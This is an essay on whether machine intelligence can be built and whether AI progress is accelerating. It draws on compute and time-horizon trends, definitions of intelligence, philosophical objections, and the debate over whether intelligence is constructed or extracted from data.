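# Can intelligence be built, and is AI progress accelerating? Moore's law, algorithms and the evidence from language and image models

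## What do "building intelligence" and "accelerating progress" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as answering questions, writing programs or drawing pictures. For much of the field's history, researchers wrote the rules by hand. Today's leading systems learn rules from examples, and they have improved quickly since the early 2010s.

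That improvement raises two old questions. The first is where intelligence comes from. On the construction view, someone or something has to assemble it through successive steps of computation and learning, each of which uses resources. On the extraction view, it already exists in data or in nature, and a good enough method can draw it out. The second question is whether AI is improving at an increasing rate or only improving fast, and how much of the gain comes from cheaper chips, larger budgets, better methods and the use of AI in AI research.

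### Neural networks

Almost all the systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the formula affects another. The formula is made up of layers of small units called neurons, because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes the answer on. For example, if a neuron receives 0.5 and 2, and its weights are 3 and −1, the sum is −0.5. A common rule turns every negative sum into zero, so this neuron would pass on zero.

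A single neuron can do very little, but many neurons stacked in layers can do much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026, says that the first layers of an image network may respond to edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The network learns these features during training; programmers don't specify them.

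Training starts with random weights, so the network's first answers are worthless. A program compares each answer with the right one and computes a single number for the error. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with new examples. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and call the total the model's compute. Compute grows with the size of the network and the number of examples, which is why large models are so expensive.

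### Models that write and models that draw

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

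The training text includes chess games, legal arguments and worked sums, and a model can lower its penalty on those only by capturing something of how they work. Developers call this first and broadest stage pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters; some recent models have over a trillion. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the report on the law blog Inside Privacy. If all eight billion people alive did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

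Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user wants. Further training partly fixes this. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Automatic checks matter because a computer can run them millions of times without a human grader.

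Reinforcement learning also helped to produce reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and invents a justification for each line. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues and chooses the coffee beans. These steps take more compute every time someone uses the model, so developers can now put additional compute into letting the finished model work for longer as well as into training.

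Most image models learn through a different exercise, called diffusion. The training program adds random noise to a picture until only static remains. The network learns to reverse this by estimating the noise in a picture so that the program can subtract it. After training, the program starts from pure static and removes a little noise at a time until a new picture emerges. A written prompt guides each step, because the network trained on pictures with captions. Most of these models save compute by working on a compressed version of the picture and expanding it at the end.

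Language and image models both learn by adjusting their weights to reduce errors. Progress in image models is harder to measure because the quality of a picture is partly a matter of taste, whereas a language model's answer to a sum is either right or wrong.

### Large, exponential, accelerating

When people call AI progress "exponential", they may mean that it is large, that it compounds at a constant rate, or that it is speeding up. One of these can be true without another. For example, savings at one per cent interest grow exponentially but very slowly, and a train travelling at a steady 300 kilometres an hour is fast but not accelerating.

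A quantity that doubles every seven months goes through 12/7 doublings a year, so it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/7, or about 3.3. One that doubles every four months goes through three doublings a year and grows by a factor of eight. The table compares a quantity that doubles every seven months throughout with one that switches to doubling every four months after the second year. The base-ten logarithm gives the height of each point on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

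| Year | Seven months throughout | Its logarithm | Four months after year 2 | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.52 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 1.03 | 10.8 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 1.55 | 86 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 116 | 2.06 | 689 | 2.84 |

On an ordinary axis, the steady quantity curves sharply upward, gaining 2.3 in the first year and about 81 in the fourth. On a logarithmic axis, it follows a straight line, rising by 0.52 every year. The same growth therefore counts as acceleration on the ordinary axis but not on the logarithmic one. The quantity whose doubling time switches to four months accelerates on both axes, with its yearly rise on the logarithmic axis increasing from 0.52 to 0.90.

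A claim of acceleration means little without a stated scale, because the same series can speed up on an ordinary axis and slow down on a logarithmic one. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 rise by growing amounts (3, 5, 7, 9), so they accelerate on an ordinary axis. But they grow by a smaller factor at each step, first 4, then 2.25, then about 1.8, so they slow down on a logarithmic axis.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the possibilities with one equation, in which the rate of change of a quantity A equals k·A^r, with k a constant. If r is 0, growth is linear. If r is ½, A grows like the squares above. If r is 1, growth is exponential, so the relative growth rate and doubling time are constant. If r is greater than 1, growth is super-exponential and eventually overtakes every exponential. In the equation, A then reaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord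 doubts that anyone in the field expects that to happen literally.

In super-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. A single fall from seven months to four only moves a trend from one exponential to a steeper one, and the growth rate then stays constant. A bend in a chart therefore doesn't by itself show whether the growth rate rose once or is still rising.

In real data, the doubling time depends heavily on the period measured. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, roughly the seven months of the example. It is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, and the 89-day rate means growth of about seventeenfold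 a year. Some of the difference reflects the choice of tasks, since METR's older task set gave 109 days for the period since 2024.

Exponential growth can also be the early part of an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential and then levels off below a ceiling. The usual formula multiplies the growth rate by (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. When A is one per cent of K, growth runs at 99 per cent of its full rate, and nobody could tell the curve from a true exponential. When A reaches half of K, the rate has halved. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time-horizon data and found that the turning point had already passed, whereas the original analysts' S-curves had put it far in the future. They offer this as a sign of how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own, and it seems fair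 to treat their turning point with the same caution.

### What goes on the axis

The choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic axis matters because people disagree about what to plot. AI ability has no unit comparable to metres for length or dollars for money.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) interprets a seven-month doubling in the length of tasks AI systems can finish as the systems becoming over three times more capable each year, and projects systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is fine, but a model that can finish tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable, just as a climber who manages 8,000-metre peaks is not necessarily twice as good as one who manages 4,000-metre peaks. The paper also raises a separate concern, that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

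Progress follows a different pattern on other measures. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best models' scores have risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Scores for models without reasoning had risen by 6 points a year. The index therefore shows a step up in speed followed by steady progress, over much the same period in which time horizons were multiplying.

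Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of time horizons before looking for a speed-up. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and only a shortening of the doubling time counts as acceleration. This convention is sensible but strict. An exponential curve on that axis would mean double-exponential growth in the horizons themselves, where the exponent also grows exponentially.

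### Why the two questions meet

The two questions are hard to separate if making intelligence takes work. OMN (2023), a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues in the post *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* that it must, because a system has to build its inferences in sequence, on top of what it already knows. One of the post's examples is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The map contains all the information needed, but finding the answer still takes work. With twenty cities, there are already some 60 million billion possible routes. Clever algorithms avoid checking most of them, so the amount of work depends on the method as well as the problem.

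If that is right about intelligence in general, the pace of AI progress should follow the growth of its inputs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate this growth from the trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in what they call effective compute.

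However, an exponential input does not guarantee an exponential output. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and each tenfold increase adds one fixed unit of ability, ability rises in a straight line, by one unit a year, and each unit takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. If ability is instead proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between.

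Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose a tighter link. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also use compute, and gets harder as the easy ones run out. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates. Together, these premises imply that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, a seven-month doubling time for time horizons would stretch to fourteen months.

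As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute varies. When they plotted horizon against compute on logarithmic axes, they got roughly straight lines with similar slopes, though the lines flattened somewhat at the top. They do not regard this as decisive.

Two of the premises are questionable. The model treats compute as the only scarce input to research, which rules out the possibility that AI researchers speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips. The premise that time horizons grow at a constant rate also looks less secure since METR published its 89-day figure, two months after the paper. If doubling times did shorten in 2024, either compute grew faster in the areas that mattered, such as reinforcement learning, or each unit of compute began to produce more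 progress. The construction view is compatible with both explanations, since finding better methods also takes experiments, but a large jump in ability that took almost no resources would be much harder to reconcile with it.

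## Can a machine be intelligent at all?

Whether a machine can be intelligent depends on what counts as intelligence, which has no agreed definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) notes that when two dozen prominent psychologists were asked to define it in the 1980s, they all gave somewhat different answers. Two definitions have been especially influential for machines: how well a system performs across many situations, and how efficiently it learns to handle new ones.

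### Two definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment μ is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, which measures the environment's complexity. The sum Υ (upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

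The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each additional bit needed to describe the environment, so one that takes 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

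On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have been rewarded, and mostly repeats them, scores higher because it earns some reward in almost every environment. However, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that no program can compute K exactly, which makes it hard to build a practical test.

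Chollet objects to measuring performance alone, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and probably could have learned other things. A chess program may only reflect the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving aside how much each task matters, its contribution to the score is roughly:

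skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the learner couldn't get from its starting state plus the simplest program that does perfectly in training. Priors are the share of the solution that the learner has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on an equally difficult task, and each starts with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience worth 0.4, for a total of 0.5. The second has to see similar examples many times, which brings its experience to 1.9 and its total to 2, so the first system scores four times as high.

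The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say, and the definitions differ most sharply on whether it is intelligent. Legg and Hutter would call an enormous look-up table intelligent if it worked in enough environments, however inefficient it was. On Chollet's definition it would score close to zero, because it starts with all the answers and learns nothing.

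Neither formula has a pass mark, but Chollet's has led to tests that do. In the puzzles of his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one into the other, then applies it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on the private puzzles of the second version, which people find easy. It also warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Accuracy can also hide differences in efficiency, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found to be more than a thousandfold between systems with similar scores.

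The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the system into interactive environments it has never seen. To succeed, it must solve them in no more moves than people need, on average. This is a demanding target, but it counts only moves, so a machine could meet it while doing an enormous amount of calculation between them.

### The argument from brains and evolution

The usual argument that a machine could meet such standards is that brains are physical, that an unguided process produced them, and that computation can in principle reproduce what matters about them. If all three claims are true, nothing rules out an intelligent machine.

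The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, which exchange electrical and chemical signals. Injuries and drugs that change those signals also change how people think. If the brain does the thinking, then at least one arrangement of ordinary matter is intelligent. Someone who believes that thought needs an immaterial soul can reject that premise, and no engineering result would force them to change their mind.

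Natural selection produced intelligence without a designer, by keeping whatever survived and reproduced, so intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it first. In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe a much simpler case, an experiment at Google, where both work. Researchers filled a simulated "soup" with random strings of 64 bytes. Only eight of the 256 possible byte values worked as program instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program and separated them again. After a few million interactions, strings appeared that copied themselves. The experiment shows that working programs can arise from random data, though a self-copying string is very far from a mind.

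The claim about computation needs the most defence. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika rely on Turing's result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. This result applies to the brain only if the brain's workings are computable. Legg and Hutter point out that no law of standard physics, including quantum theory, is known to be uncomputable, and that even in an uncomputable universe a close approximation would probably be enough. It would count against their view if someone proved an upper limit on Υ, their measure of intelligence, for feasible machines and people scored above it, because people would then have to have some uncomputable element.

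I find no serious gap in this argument about behaviour, but it doesn't establish how hard an intelligent machine would be to build. Evolution took billions of years to produce intelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that cognition may be computation but deny that anyone can build it in practice. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

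### Turing's child machine

In 1950 Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of general-purpose computers, estimated that writing a program for an adult mind by hand might occupy about sixty people for fifty years. To reduce that work, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. Chollet quotes his guess that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

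Turing expected to need several attempts at the child machine, and he compared the process to evolution. Changes to the program would act as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement would replace natural selection, which he hoped would make the process faster than evolution. Teaching would include rewards and punishments. Modern training follows this plan fairly closely. The random starting weights correspond to the blank sheets Turing imagined in a child's brain, and reinforcement learning provides the rewards.

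Chollet thinks human infants probably start with some built-in knowledge, unlike a blank notebook. He designed ARC to assume roughly the same knowledge and no more. If he is right, a machine that starts out blank has to make up for what evolution gave the child, either through its design or through far more experience.

### Searle and understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese. The man copies out the symbols the rules prescribe and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer also only manipulates symbols according to rules, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

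A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still not understand any Chinese. Legg and Hutter argue that their measure already captures understanding to some extent if it affects performance. If it doesn't, they see no practical reason to care about it, and aren't sure how anyone would define it. They treat consciousness the same way, without denying that it exists.

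This sets Searle's question aside without refuting him. Searle assumes that the room gives perfect answers, so no exam result could show that he was wrong. The same is true of any claim that machines lack consciousness, if the claim implies no difference in behaviour. The objections of Dreyfus, LeCun, Kelly and van Rooij are mostly about what machines can do, or what resources they would need, and the systems of 2026 provide evidence on those questions.

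### Tacit skill and models of the world

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human expertise rests on skills people can't put into words. An experienced driver doesn't consult rules about when to brake, and a person who recognises a friend can't list the measurements of the friend's face. Dreyfus argued that writing more rules wouldn't help, because applying them would also require knowing which ones mattered in each situation. He thought this know-how depended on having a body and growing up in a human world.

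Dreyfus was largely right about rules. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika concede that programmers failed to write down procedures for even simple everyday abilities, such as recognising objects or understanding basic language, and still don't know how. But neural networks have since learned such abilities from examples. Language models handle ordinary conversation without a body, which counts against the stronger version of his view. Physical skill is a better test of the rest of it.

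Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he objects to language models as the way to get there. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he describes three limits.

Next-word prediction is manageable because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to assign a probability to every possible next frame of a video, and most of a frame's details are unpredictable anyway. LeCun wants systems to predict a simplified description instead, much as physicists can predict a gas's pressure without tracking each molecule. His method trains one network to produce the descriptions and another to predict them. Training can fail if the first network learns to give the same description of everything, which makes prediction trivially easy.

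LeCun also argues that a pure language model lacks a world model, which would predict the result of a possible action from the present state of the world. A system with a world model could search for actions that lead to a goal, even in a situation it had never encountered. He adds that developers hire experts to write good answers for training, but users can ask an unlimited number of questions, and a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly fail on an easy one.

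LeCun accepts part of this reply. Some systems generate many candidate answers and use another network to choose among them, which he calls a very primitive form of search. He also accepts that automatic checks can replace human raters for programs and proofs. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so their training can't have contained the answers. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that language models need training for every situation they may meet. The proofs are much weaker evidence about how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen, where mistakes can do damage and nobody can check a million attempts. LeCun has a stake in the debate, since he now chairs a laboratory, AMI Labs, and works on the alternative, but others can test the predictions that follow from his argument.

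### Kelly's case against superhuman AI

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) accepts that machines can think, and expects them to think in ways that no animal does. But he denies that they will become superhuman in the sense people fear, and gives five reasons.

Kelly mainly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel remembers the locations of thousands of acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, yet neither is smarter than a person overall. This is a good objection to charts that put mice, people and machines on one line. Legg and Hutter's formula produces a single number, but only because they chose how much weight to give each environment. Still, a system that did better than another at everything would score higher under any reasonable weighting. Kelly predicts that no single machine will do everything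 people do better than they do, which is a claim about the future rather than about what "smarter" means.

He also argues that no mind is general, because every design involves trade-offs and specialists beat generalists. LeCun agrees and cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems give every possible problem equal weight, whereas their measure gives simple environments more weight. The real world is highly structured, so a method that exploits this structure can do well on a very wide range of real problems, and a system could be more general than a person without being perfectly general.

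Kelly observes that computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory. When they must work in real time, what they are made of matters, and he expects very human-like thought to require something like living brain tissue. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika agree that today's chips are an inefficient way to imitate a brain, whose neurons all work at once on locally stored information. But Kelly's argument applies to copying human thought. His own comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings, suggests that a machine could reach the same results by other means.

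Kelly's fourth objection is that intelligence must have a limit, and that people might already be close to it. There may well be a limit, but cheap chess computers show that people are nowhere near it in chess, and he offers no evidence that they are near it elsewhere. In 2017 he added that AI's inputs were growing exponentially but its abilities were not. The time horizons that METR measures have since doubled repeatedly, though that doesn't mean intelligence has. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation, which fits the construction view.

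Kelly's last objection is to "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that cells take time to grow, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. This seems right for much of biology and physics, but it has less force in mathematics and programming, which seldom need physical experiments. The objection also concerns how quickly an intelligent machine could change the world, not whether anyone can build one.

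### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

Van Rooij and colleagues make the most formal objection. They set out to prove that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. In their proof, a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, collects examples of situations and what people do in them. The engineer must then find a program that fits in the available memory and behaves roughly as people do.

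The assumptions are deliberately generous. Dr. Ingenia has unbiased, error-free samples of human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The method needs only a modest chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses to a situation are human-like, for example, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.

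The proof works by contradiction. It uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a computer receives examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer. Either some small, fast program predicts the answer every time, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer has to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions.

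Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could feed it the bit strings as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on new examples. After enough repetitions, a program that beat chance would show that a perfect predictor existed, and failure would indicate that none did. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it properly.

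*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The data in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, but human behaviour is more constrained. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and sentences mostly follow grammar. The proof shows that no method can quickly learn every possible pattern, but its conclusion also requires human behaviour to be one of the hard patterns, which nobody has shown.

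Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The same proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The networks succeeded partly because their design suited images. Researchers call such a built-in leaning an inductive bias, and a proof about human cognition would have to show that no suitable bias exists.

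No known method solves every case of the travelling-salesman problem quickly, but *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* points out that the problem becomes almost trivial when the cities lie on a circle. The paper credits van Rooij with making a related objection earlier, that requiring fast solutions for every input could wrongly exclude plausible theories of human thought.

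One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads, including ones whose results can't be learned from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this, since working memory is small and people use pen and paper for long calculations. If the written steps are in the data, learning becomes easier. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved human-like AI infeasible, not that he has proved it feasible.

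Even a repaired proof would not settle whether machines can be intelligent, because it would concern only the imitation of human behaviour. Neither Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence nor Chollet's requires a machine to behave like a person. A system could fail every careful test of human-likeness and still learn new skills quickly, or achieve its goals in more environments than any human.

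## Is intelligence constructed step by step or extracted from data?

If an intelligent machine is possible, how soon one could arrive depends partly on where its intelligence would come from. If intelligence has to be constructed step by step, AI can advance only as fast as people can pay for each step of learning, but if it can be extracted from data, a better method might produce a great deal of it at once.

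### The case for construction

OMN's argument in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* starts from two limits on learning. The first is the "maximum inference", OMN's term for everything that follows from the data. If somebody has three siblings, the first male and the second female, no amount of intelligence will reveal the sex of the third from that alone. The second limit is how much of the maximum inference a learner can reach, which OMN thinks is far less. Cryptography depends on this gap. An encrypted message often contains enough information to identify the original, but nobody without the key can do the computation needed to recover it.

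Suppose a discovery takes at least a thousand steps of reasoning from scratch, and a very clever system seems to skip half of them. OMN argues that either the system already knew something that replaced the missing steps, or the true minimum was below a thousand. The only way to go faster is to reuse knowledge from elsewhere, and something had to produce that knowledge too.

Learning builds on itself. As a child, OMN multiplied by repeated addition, then memorised the one-digit products and used them in a method for multiplying longer numbers. Each stored result reduced the work needed for the next. Neural networks also store patterns and reuse them, sometimes for unexpected tasks. OMN mentions that GPT-2, a language model, can identify images reasonably well with few changes.

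A network can start with an inductive bias that suits its task, which OMN counts as built-in knowledge. Older image networks, for example, looked at a small window of the picture at a time, so they could still recognize an object that had moved a few pixels. In the extreme case, a network's random starting weights might happen to match those of a fully trained one, giving it the same knowledge without any learning. That is too unlikely to happen in practice, so the knowledge has to come from training, from evolution or from a designer who acquired it earlier.

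OMN concludes that training must be slow, especially at the start, and that nothing goes instantly from knowing nothing to superintelligence. It still expects superintelligence to be possible.

The logic is sound, but it proves less than it seems to, because OMN doesn't estimate the minimum number of steps for any discovery. OMN allows in a footnote that discovering gravity might take relatively little computation, given the right data. In the comments, a reader pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, so the head start evolution gives us might fit in a small file. The figure surprised OMN, who replied that turning DNA into a person may use a lot of information from outside the DNA.

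OMN remarked in passing in 2023 that reinforcement learning had disappointed because it started from nothing, and that it would become much easier on top of a language model. Developers later built reasoning models this way.

### The case for extraction

In *A Camera, Not an Engine*, an essay from late 2023, the writer Venkatesh Rao compares modern AI to the James Webb Space Telescope. He thinks AI researchers have discovered that intelligence is a latent property of data. In his view, training makes this intelligence visible rather than manufacturing it, just as the telescope photographs galaxies that already exist.

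His main evidence is that the machinery is simple. Older AI programs had far more code and far less data, yet they did much less. He also repeats a claim that the differences between leading models come mostly from their training data. He treats "seven billion parameters" as a measurement of a dataset, because a fifty-word text could never fill a model of that size and a hundred internets wouldn't fit into it. If he is right, people could apply the same method to data on sunspots or ocean currents and find other kinds of intelligence there.

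A simple procedure can still produce complex results. Rao compares AI to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that comes from the formula z² + c. The example fits the construction view at least as well as the extraction view, because no dataset contains the shape and a computer can draw it only by applying the formula repeatedly.

The thesis that intelligence is compression gives the extraction view a mathematical form. A program that predicts the next symbol in a text can also compress the text, by giving short codes to the symbols it expects. A symbol with probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Language models minimise the same quantity in pretraining, with a different logarithm base. Better prediction therefore allows better compression, and a model can do either well only by finding patterns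 in the text.

The essay *Compression Presupposes Its Object* sets out this thesis in detail in order to reject it. One piece of evidence for the thesis is a 2023 experiment by Delétang and colleagues, in which a language model compressed images better than PNG and audio better than FLAC, though its designers had built it for neither. But the comparison favours the model because it ignores the model's size. Its 70 billion parameters would take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and anyone unpacking the files would need all of them.

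Compression can also measure how well a model's knowledge applies beyond its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares ten models on text from before and after their training data ends. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. A seven-billion-parameter model trained only on text up to 1913 compressed earlier text to 1.24 bits per byte and later text to 1.60, an increase of 30 per cent. Across the ten models, the increase ranged from 19 to 42 per cent. Most of what the models had learned still applied to later text, but their data lacked some of what they needed to compress it equally well. Changes in vocabulary or in the kind of text may explain part of the gap.

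One objection in *Compression Presupposes Its Object* is that compressing the table of stored replies in Ned Block's conversation machine would save space without making the machine intelligent. This is doubtful, because a short program that gave all the same replies would have to work most of them out. A better objection is that an intelligent agent also has to choose what to do. Even AIXI, the theoretical ideal that supporters of the compression thesis cite, combines a compressor that learns about the world with a separate planner that picks actions.

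### How much could a mind infer from a falling apple?

Yudkowsky (2008) makes the boldest claim for extraction in *That Alien Message*, a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over about a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Another picture arrives ten years later, and then another. The third shows them how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth they can predict what they will see.

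Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

One bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Thirty perfectly informative bits could therefore single out one possibility in a billion, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. The ideal reasoner would use Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer could run, gives shorter ones more weight, and updates the weights with each new bit. No real machine can do this, since it takes infinite computing power.

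A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits don't help. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. The video would show both apples falling in the same direction rather than towards each other, which looks like evidence against masses attracting each other. The same footage would also fit a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or a ground that pulls on everything equally. Extra frames soon stop helping, because the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

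Telling these explanations apart requires isolating the force, which Henry Cavendish did with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by software that does not model general relativity.

This refutes the claim that a few frames would make general relativity a likely explanation. Yudkowsky claimed only that it would be one of the explanations considered. That is harder to refute but also less significant, since a program that lists every possible theory will eventually include general relativity.

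Einstein's route to general relativity is a better test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses it to argue against the idea that discovery is compression. When Einstein began in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A machine designed only to find a shorter description of the data might have added Vulcan too. Einstein was trying to remove a conflict between theories, and he relied on thought experiments about acceleration and gravity.

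That history partly supports Yudkowsky, since Einstein reached general relativity when hardly any data required it. But it took him eight years. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had written down nearly the right equations, but discarded them because they wrongly thought the equations didn't match Newton's in weak gravity. As Zahavy tells it, correcting that mistake took about two years. The delay came from their reasoning, since the evidence they needed was already available.

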